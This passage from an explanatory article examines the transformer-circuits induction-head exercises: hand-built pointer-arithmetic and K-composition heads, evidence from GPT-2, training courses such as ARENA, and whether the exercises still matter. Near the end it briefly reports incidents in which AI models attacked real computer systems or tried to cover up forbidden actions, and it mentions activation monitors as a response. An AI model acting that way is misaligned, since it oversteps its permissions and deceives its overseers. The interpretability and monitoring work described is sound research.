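Another problem is that the self-avoidance penalty also applies to neighbouring positions. In the text "A A", head 1 at the second A should attend to the first. With only the π/8 frequency and β = 5, the penalty is 5 for the current token and 4.6 for its neighbour, so the first A gets only 59% of the attention. With both frequencies, it gets more than 99%.

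Raising β doesn't work in general, because M is negative at some distances, which turns the penalty into a bonus. With both frequencies and β = 5, an unrelated token six positions back gains 8.5 points. If a content match were worth 10 instead of 20, that token would beat a true match three positions back, which would score 8.1. Longer texts also need slower waves as well as fast ones, because the pattern from these two frequencies repeats every 16 tokens and gives a copy exactly 16 positions back the same penalty as the current token.

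Finally, a token with no earlier copy still produces a pointer. At C in "A B C A", head 1 attends to C itself and copies position 2. Head 2's query then matches position 3, which the causal mask hides, so C has the highest remaining score and the model would predict another C. Adding a start token would fix this only if head 1 also scored it above the current token.

### Which models can use it

Part (e) works only if W_V can read a token's position from the residual stream. GPT-2 allows this because it adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Rotary models and those of Elhage and colleagues don't add position information to the residual stream, so they need the method in Exercise 3.

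However, rotary encoding already provides almost everything needed for parts (b) and (c). It turns the query at position n by αn and the key at position m by αm. If a head's query and key are the same constant vector for every token, the score is cos α(n−m), as in part (b). Turning the constant query back by α moves the peak to the previous token. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) identifies previous-token heads and "diagonal" heads and studies how rotary encoding helps to build them. A rotary model can perform induction by pairing this kind of previous-token head with the second head from Exercise 3.

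Position can still get into the stream by other routes. The causal mask alone provides it, since a token at position n, counting from 1, can attend to only n tokens. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses this in a three-layer construction with no position encoding. One dimension of the embedding is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens reads 1/n from it. The first layer recovers the position and writes it into the stream. The construction then uses the position to make a previous-token head, but a later head could in principle copy it instead.

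Trained rotary models carry position information in their residual streams. Wang fed random tokens to three models from the Pythia family and averaged the stream vectors at each position in a middle layer. Wang then deleted the two directions in which these averages varied most, which removed between 32% and 88% of the models' gain from repeated text. The deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4 to 9 nats, so it damaged the models generally and is only weak evidence that induction in these models depends on position vectors.

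### The evidence from GPT-2

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports seeing evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2. It describes the same steps as parts (d) to (f): an earlier head copies the position of a previous occurrence of the current token, and the induction head rotates that position forward by one token. The description is one paragraph long and includes no measurements. The models in the paper's main experiments can't use the mechanism, for the same reason as those in the 2021 paper.

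The shape of GPT-2's position vectors suits rotation. The model learns a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions, and its design doesn't require sines and cosines. Yet *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* reports that in GPT-2 small, three suitably chosen dimensions out of 768 explain about 90% of the variance between the vectors, which trace out a helix in those dimensions. Of nine GPT-2 models, all but GPT-2 XL showed a clear helix. Moving one step along a helix takes a rotation and a small shift along its axis. Gibson (2025) found that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which also suits rotation, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

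The same shape is less suitable for pointing at one exact token. A smooth curve in three dimensions consists mostly of slow waves, so neighbouring positions look similar. To tell them apart, a head would have to amplify the small remaining variation or use other information.

Even previous-token heads may not use the method in part (c). Rotating the query forward by a quarter turn, instead of back by one step, gives a score of sin α(m−n), which rises with m near the current position. The causal mask hides later tokens, so if the head also avoids attending to the current token, as in part (d), the previous token has the highest remaining score. Some early previous-token heads in GPT-2 small appear to work this way.

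GPT-2 small contains parts that resemble head 1. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports that on repeated random tokens, one head in the first layer puts 72% of its attention on the earlier copy of the current token. The paper also identifies five heads in the second and third layers that write position along new directions, as part (e) requires. Removing those directions from the heads' outputs raised the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0003 for other heads in the second layer. However, these five heads write the current token's own position, whereas a pointer-arithmetic head would have to copy the position of an earlier token. Three of the five attend mainly to the start token, which has the same value vector every time, and their output varies with position mostly because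 the amount of attention they give it varies.

The weights give more support to K-composition. In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, one previous-token head in the fifth layer has the strongest K-composition with all five induction heads. Almost all heads outside the second and third layers read the original position vectors less than chance would predict. The induction heads come after the fifth layer, so their keys are unlikely to read position exactly the way part (f) requires. They could read a rewritten version of it, like the one Adler and colleagues found, so the map doesn't rule out pointer arithmetic. The map also shows only which connections the weights allow, not how much the model uses them.

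Wang got a similar result by deleting the two main directions of the learned position vectors in the GPT-2 models. This removed 31% of the gain from repeated text in GPT-2 small, but only about 2% in the medium and large models, so induction in the larger models hardly depends on those directions. The test can't show which of the two algorithms the models use, though, because K-composition also needs position to find the previous token, and rewritten position information could remain after the deletion.

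Behaviour is even harder to interpret. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) examined the GPT-2 small head with the strongest induction pattern. Its attention scores were high for the right token and also raised for tokens within about two positions of it. A blurry pointer would produce this pattern, since M falls off gradually around its peak, but so would K-composition with a first head that attends to the last few tokens instead of only the previous one. Ji-An and colleagues mainly study a model of human memory in which recalling a word also brings back the context in which it appeared. They show that the model's equations resemble those of a Q-composition induction head, with a slowly changing context in place of the position vector, but this doesn't establish which mechanism GPT-2 uses.

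The two hand-built algorithms compare as follows:

| | Pointer arithmetic (Exercise 2) | Copied predecessor (Exercise 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 attends to | An earlier copy of the current token | The previous token |
| Head 1 copies | That copy's position | The previous token's identity |
| Head 2 matches | The copied position plus one with each token's position | The current token with each token's stored predecessor |
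| Composition | Q-composition | K-composition |
| Values must contain position | Yes | No |
| Two earlier copies | Averages their positions, so attention can land between the right answers | Splits attention between the right answers |
| No earlier copy | Points to the token after the current one, which the mask hides | Spreads attention evenly |

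## How the exercises and hand-built models have been used to train researchers

There is little evidence about who has learned from the exercises. Anthropic's researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the problems helped them, but they didn't mention other users. No one appears to have published a count of the people who have worked through the set, or a test of whether it helped them.

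The clearest sign of wider use is a link in the deep learning curriculum that Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, wrote for newcomers who already know the basics. *Chapter 8* covers interpretability. Hilton recommends one reading, on circuits in an image classifier, and lists eight optional ones, including the 2021 framework paper, with a note that it has accompanying exercises and videos. For the chapter's own exercise, students choose between working out how a small network recognizes handwritten digits and finding the induction heads in GPT-2, so they can finish the chapter without opening the problem set.

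In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a student who chose the second option reports spending about eight hours on it, most of them on material from ARENA, a coding course for people moving into AI safety research.

The closest thing to a first-hand account comes from the blog *Fruit of Preterition*, whose writer had only glanced at the set. The writer describes a similar exercise of their own, designing an induction head from two attention layers with no MLPs. They think it helped a lot, but admit that they, like other people, tend to overestimate their own understanding. One person's opinion of a similar exercise is weak evidence about the 2021 set.

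University courses also teach the framework paper. For example, the slides for *Fundamentals*, a lecture at Heidelberg University, cover the residual stream and one-layer attention-only models. But a lecturer can teach the paper without assigning the exercises, so such courses aren't evidence that students do them.

### From paper to code

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the framework paper and later worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has written two guides for beginners that put much more weight on code. In 2022 Nanda advised them to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models. To show that they understood transformers, they had to write their own GPT-2 in a notebook with automatic tests. Reading the framework paper was optional, and Nanda suggested only the first half, which ends before the two-layer models. The second half covers composition and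 induction heads, which the three exercises drill. Beginners would instead learn about induction heads from coding tutorials by Callum McDougall, which use Nanda's software library TransformerLens to record and change a model's internal activations.

Nanda's main reason was fast feedback, since someone who knows the basics can run a simple experiment on a small model within minutes. Pencil-and-paper problems give slower feedback. Exercise 3 has no printed solution, so a reader who makes a mistake has to find it by multiplying out the matrices.

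By September 2025 Nanda was telling beginners to spend at most a month on the basics. After that come two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, and then longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks. Beginners still code a transformer from scratch, but the techniques Nanda calls essential all involve running a model:

- activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to see what changes
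- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations
- sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that are easier to interpret
- finding the texts that activate a feature most strongly

Nanda advises learners to know each technique well enough to code it. He also suggests describing it to a language model with Ferrando and colleagues' primer in its context and asking for corrections.

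ARENA's introductory material follows the same approach. In *ARENA 2.0*, the chapter on transformers and interpretability takes eight days. Learners build a transformer, use TransformerLens to find induction heads in a two-layer model, and find the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the right name. BlueDot's *Unit 2*, a resource list from an organization that runs AI safety courses, lists the introduction to induction heads as a main resource and the name-completion circuit as optional.

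Researchers usually locate an induction head by giving the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. Suppose the sequence has 50 tokens, numbered from 0. The token at position 60 is then a copy of the one at position 10, so an induction head at position 60 should attend to position 11. A head's induction score is the average attention it gives to the correct position across the second copy. ARENA's learners then examine the weights, multiplying out the OV circuit to check that the head copies tokens and testing whether its keys read from a previous-token head. This is the same algebra as in the 2021 set, applied to trained matrices.

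In early 2026, ARENA added a large amount of new material, with one or two days of work on each topic. Much of it concerns the behavior of whole models, such as why training on a narrow harmful task can make a model behave badly in general, or how to build an AI agent that investigates another model. The exercise set closest to circuit analysis covers attribution graphs, which map how strongly a model's features influence one another on a given text. Learners write the code for these graphs from scratch, including the steps that measure each influence and remove the unimportant ones.

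ARENA's designers also changed their advice about AI assistance. They used to tell learners to do the exercises without a coding assistant, partly because working out attention's matrix multiplications oneself is important for understanding. They now lean towards having more people use language models to get through the material faster and do only selected exercises themselves.

### What each kind of exercise tests

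Writing weights for an algorithm shows that a transformer could run it, but even a perfect answer to Exercise 2 doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses pointer arithmetic.

Finding a head in a trained model has the opposite weakness, because a learner can succeed without knowing how the head works. In the worked examples for Exercises 2 and 3, the second head attends almost entirely to the right token, so the two exercises' algorithms would get nearly the same induction score. A head that always attended 49 tokens back would also score well in the 50-token test, and the learner would have to try sequences of other lengths to notice. To tell the two algorithms apart, the learner has to check whether the earlier head's output enters the queries or the keys.

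Following the algebra may not be enough to build an intuition for it. In *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, a learner could follow the QK and OV equations but lacked an intuition for them, and worked on two of Nanda's beginner problems.

Some research problems for newcomers combine the two skills. One, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is to search GPT-2 small for induction heads that work by pointer arithmetic. Another is to find out whether a third layer fixes a known fault in two-layer models, whose induction heads misfire when a token has appeared several times with different tokens after it.

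In the text "A B A C A", the hand-built K-composition head treats B and C equally, while the pointer-arithmetic pair, with the frequencies and penalty from the worked example, puts nearly all its attention on C. The pair does this because head 1's self-avoidance penalty happens to favor the A two tokens back over the A four tokens back by about 6.5 points. Other frequencies could reverse that preference, so a learner would need to try texts with different spacings before concluding anything about a trained head.

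### Compilers and recipes

Other researchers have also written transformer weights deliberately, though nothing shows that they took the idea from the exercises. RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, came out about six months before the problem set. In RASP-like notation, the algorithm from Exercise 3 takes three lines:

```
prev  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
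match = select(prev, tokens, ==)
next  = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The first line is head 1, and the other two are head 2. `select` corresponds to a QK circuit, and `aggregate` to an OV circuit.

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, much like the separate blocks in Exercise 3. Unlike the exercises, it also uses MLP layers to compute functions of the variables. Its main purpose is to provide models whose algorithm is known, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers that algorithm. Lindner and colleagues also compressed compiled models into smaller residual streams to study how features come to share dimensions.

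One drawback of using a compiler to learn the algebra is that it does the work the exercises leave to the reader. Using few dimensions also matters less with a compiler. Tracr gives every position its own dimension, so a previous-token head for a text of n tokens needs a QK matrix of rank n − 1. For a short text, the rotation in Exercise 2 achieves the same result with queries and keys of only four numbers each.

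*The Transformer Cookbook* (October 2025) is closer to the 2021 format. It collects recipes, previously scattered across many theoretical papers, for encoding algorithms directly in a transformer's weights. They range from arithmetic in MLP layers to moving information with attention. It is partly for newcomers and covers the MLP constructions that the exercises leave out. However, readers get less practice from a finished recipe than from deriving it themselves.

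### Whether parameter-level practice is still worthwhile

The best argument for the exercises is that researchers still use the algebra they practice. Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to explain why a head attends where it does. They split its attention score into interactions between features, the same kind of expansion that separates Q- from K-composition. In 2026, Wang's map of GPT-2 small and Yamagiwa and colleagues' measure of how heads connect relied on the subspaces that heads read from and write to.

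Even the warm-up question about rank has a direct use. In a 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a replacement for a model's attention layer, with heads that should be easier to interpret. If the original model did induction with a QK circuit of one rank and an OV circuit of another, the training penalty encouraged the replacement to use a single head with those two ranks. The researchers found some heads that seemed to perform induction, and others that predicted a specific token from the current token and an earlier one. The results were always somewhat messy, and the researchers thought this was most likely because they hadn't optimized the training well.

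The main argument against the exercises is that real models are much less tidy. The exercises have no MLP layers, and the solution to Exercise 3 gives each of its four tokens a separate dimension. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so its token vectors have to overlap. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Someone who has practiced only on separate blocks of zeros and ones may expect a trained head to read one thing at a time.

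Recent work on MLP neurons suggests that they may be easier to interpret than researchers believed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. The two studies aren't independent, since both come from the interpretability company Goodfire and share an author.

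Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This consistency across layers fits the exercises' description of the stream, in which one layer writes a vector and later layers can read it unchanged. But neurons that add one concept at a time don't give 50,257 tokens separate dimensions, so attention heads still have to read from a stream in which tokens share dimensions.

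Another objection is that the field's goals have changed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards solving specific safety problems. Nanda now thinks reducing a whole model to something a person can understand is "basically doomed". In Nanda's view, models have some understandable high-level structure and a very long tail of minor heuristics that matter little in practice.

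Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers want monitors that read internal activations. Another is a growing need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, since these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

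Writing out a four-dimensional attention head is poor preparation for most of that work. The change of priorities therefore weakens the case for giving the exercises to every new interpretability researcher. This matters much less for people who build or check tools for explaining attention, because they still need to know which matrix products affect a head's behavior. The newer courses also keep some practice at this level. ARENA's designers recommend building a transformer from scratch before starting the 2026 material.
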